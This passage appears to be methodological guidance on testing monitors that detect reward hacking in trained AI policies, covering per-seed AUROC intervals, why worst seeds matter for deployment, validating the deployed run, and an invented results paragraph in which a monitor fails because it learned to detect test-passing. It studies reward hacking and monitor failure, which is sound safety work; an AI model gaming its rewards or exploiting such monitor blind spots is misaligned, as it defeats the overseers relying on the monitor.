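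A policy that never misbehaves also can't show whether a monitor detects misbehavior. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reported no reward hacking in its trained agents, but they trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The paper acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

Zhou and Tao's policy with a single honest solution and all ten policies that Jiang and colleagues trained without a penalty are uninformative because they produced almost no honest solutions. Adding seeds doesn't help if every seed produces too few honest solutions.

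A team can classify seeds by setting a minimum acceptable AUROC in advance and comparing it with each seed's confidence interval. The monitor works on a seed if the whole interval is above the minimum, and the seed is contrary if the whole interval is below it. If the interval includes the minimum, the seed is uninformative until the team collects more cases.

Only informative seeds count towards *n* in the failure-rate calculation. If the monitor works on three of five seeds and the other two are uninformative, the upper bound on its failure rate is 63%, not 45%. A policy that rarely hacks may be the one a company deploys, so the team should report that the monitor is untested on it instead of excluding it as they would a collapsed policy.

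### Validating the run in use

A deployed monitor usually guards one policy from one training run. If that run is seed 5, its users get an AUROC of 0.12 despite the good results on the other four seeds. The worst seed is therefore more relevant to deployment than the mean, although a new run can still score lower. If all runs come from the same process and ties are impossible, the next run has a one in *n* + 1 chance of scoring below all *n* earlier ones, which is 17% after five runs.

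Results from one run also transfer imperfectly to the next. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* used the test labels to pick the best checkpoint of each graph detector, which beat the last checkpoint by 5.32 points on average. When the choice came from a different seed, the gain was only 2.55 points, and for two detectors the chosen checkpoint was worse than the last one. Some of the lost gain may be noise from picking the best score. Still, a monitor's layer or threshold chosen on one policy may not suit another.

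The run in use therefore needs its own validation. If the team can label cases, 40 attempts could be enough to reveal a strong inversion on the deployed policy. With 20 hacks and 20 honest attempts, the standard error of an uninformative monitor's AUROC is 0.092, so a value of 0.12 would be about four standard errors below chance. By comparison, the team would have to train 29 policies for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects one in ten. Setting an alarm threshold takes more labels, because 20 honest attempts are too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 1%. The team should also repeat the validation after any further training of the policy.

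Reliable labels for strategic deception may not exist. Without them, the team has to rely on failure rates from other policies or tasks, and those rates are very uncertain with only a handful of seeds.

### A model results paragraph

The paragraph below reports the invented example. Every detail except the five AUROCs is newly invented. If the team had not found a cause, it would list what it had ruled out and say the failure remains unexplained.

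> The team trained five policies that differed only in their policy seed, tested one frozen monitor on 200 attempts from each, and excluded no seeds. The AUROCs, with 95% intervals from resampling the problems, were 0.96 on seed 1 (0.93–0.99; 82 hacks), 0.95 on seed 2 (0.91–0.99; 75 hacks), 0.97 on seed 3 (0.94–1.00; 90 hacks), 0.94 on seed 4 (0.90–0.98; 68 hacks) and 0.12 on seed 5 (0.07–0.17; 71 hacks). One failure in five gives a 95% interval of 0.5% to 72% for the share of policies on which the monitor would fail. A reader who did not know the scores confirmed 20 labels from seed 5, a separate script reproduced all five AUROCs from the raw scores, and 200 new attempts from seed 5 gave an AUROC of 0.14. Two more detectors, fitted on the same data with different detector seeds, scored 0.10 and 0.15 on seed 5 and at least 0.92 on the other policies. In the fitting data, nearly every hack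 passed the visible test and nearly every honest attempt failed it. Attempts from seeds 1 to 4 followed the same pattern, but 63 of the 71 hacks from seed 5 failed the test and 118 of the 129 honest attempts passed it. On all five seeds, the monitor ranked honest passes above failed hacks, which indicates that it had learned to detect passing. After the team added 100 failed hacks and honest passes to the fitting data, the refitted monitor scored 0.93 on held-out attempts from seed 5 and between 0.92 and 0.95 on the other seeds. The team has not yet tested the refitted monitor on a sixth policy.
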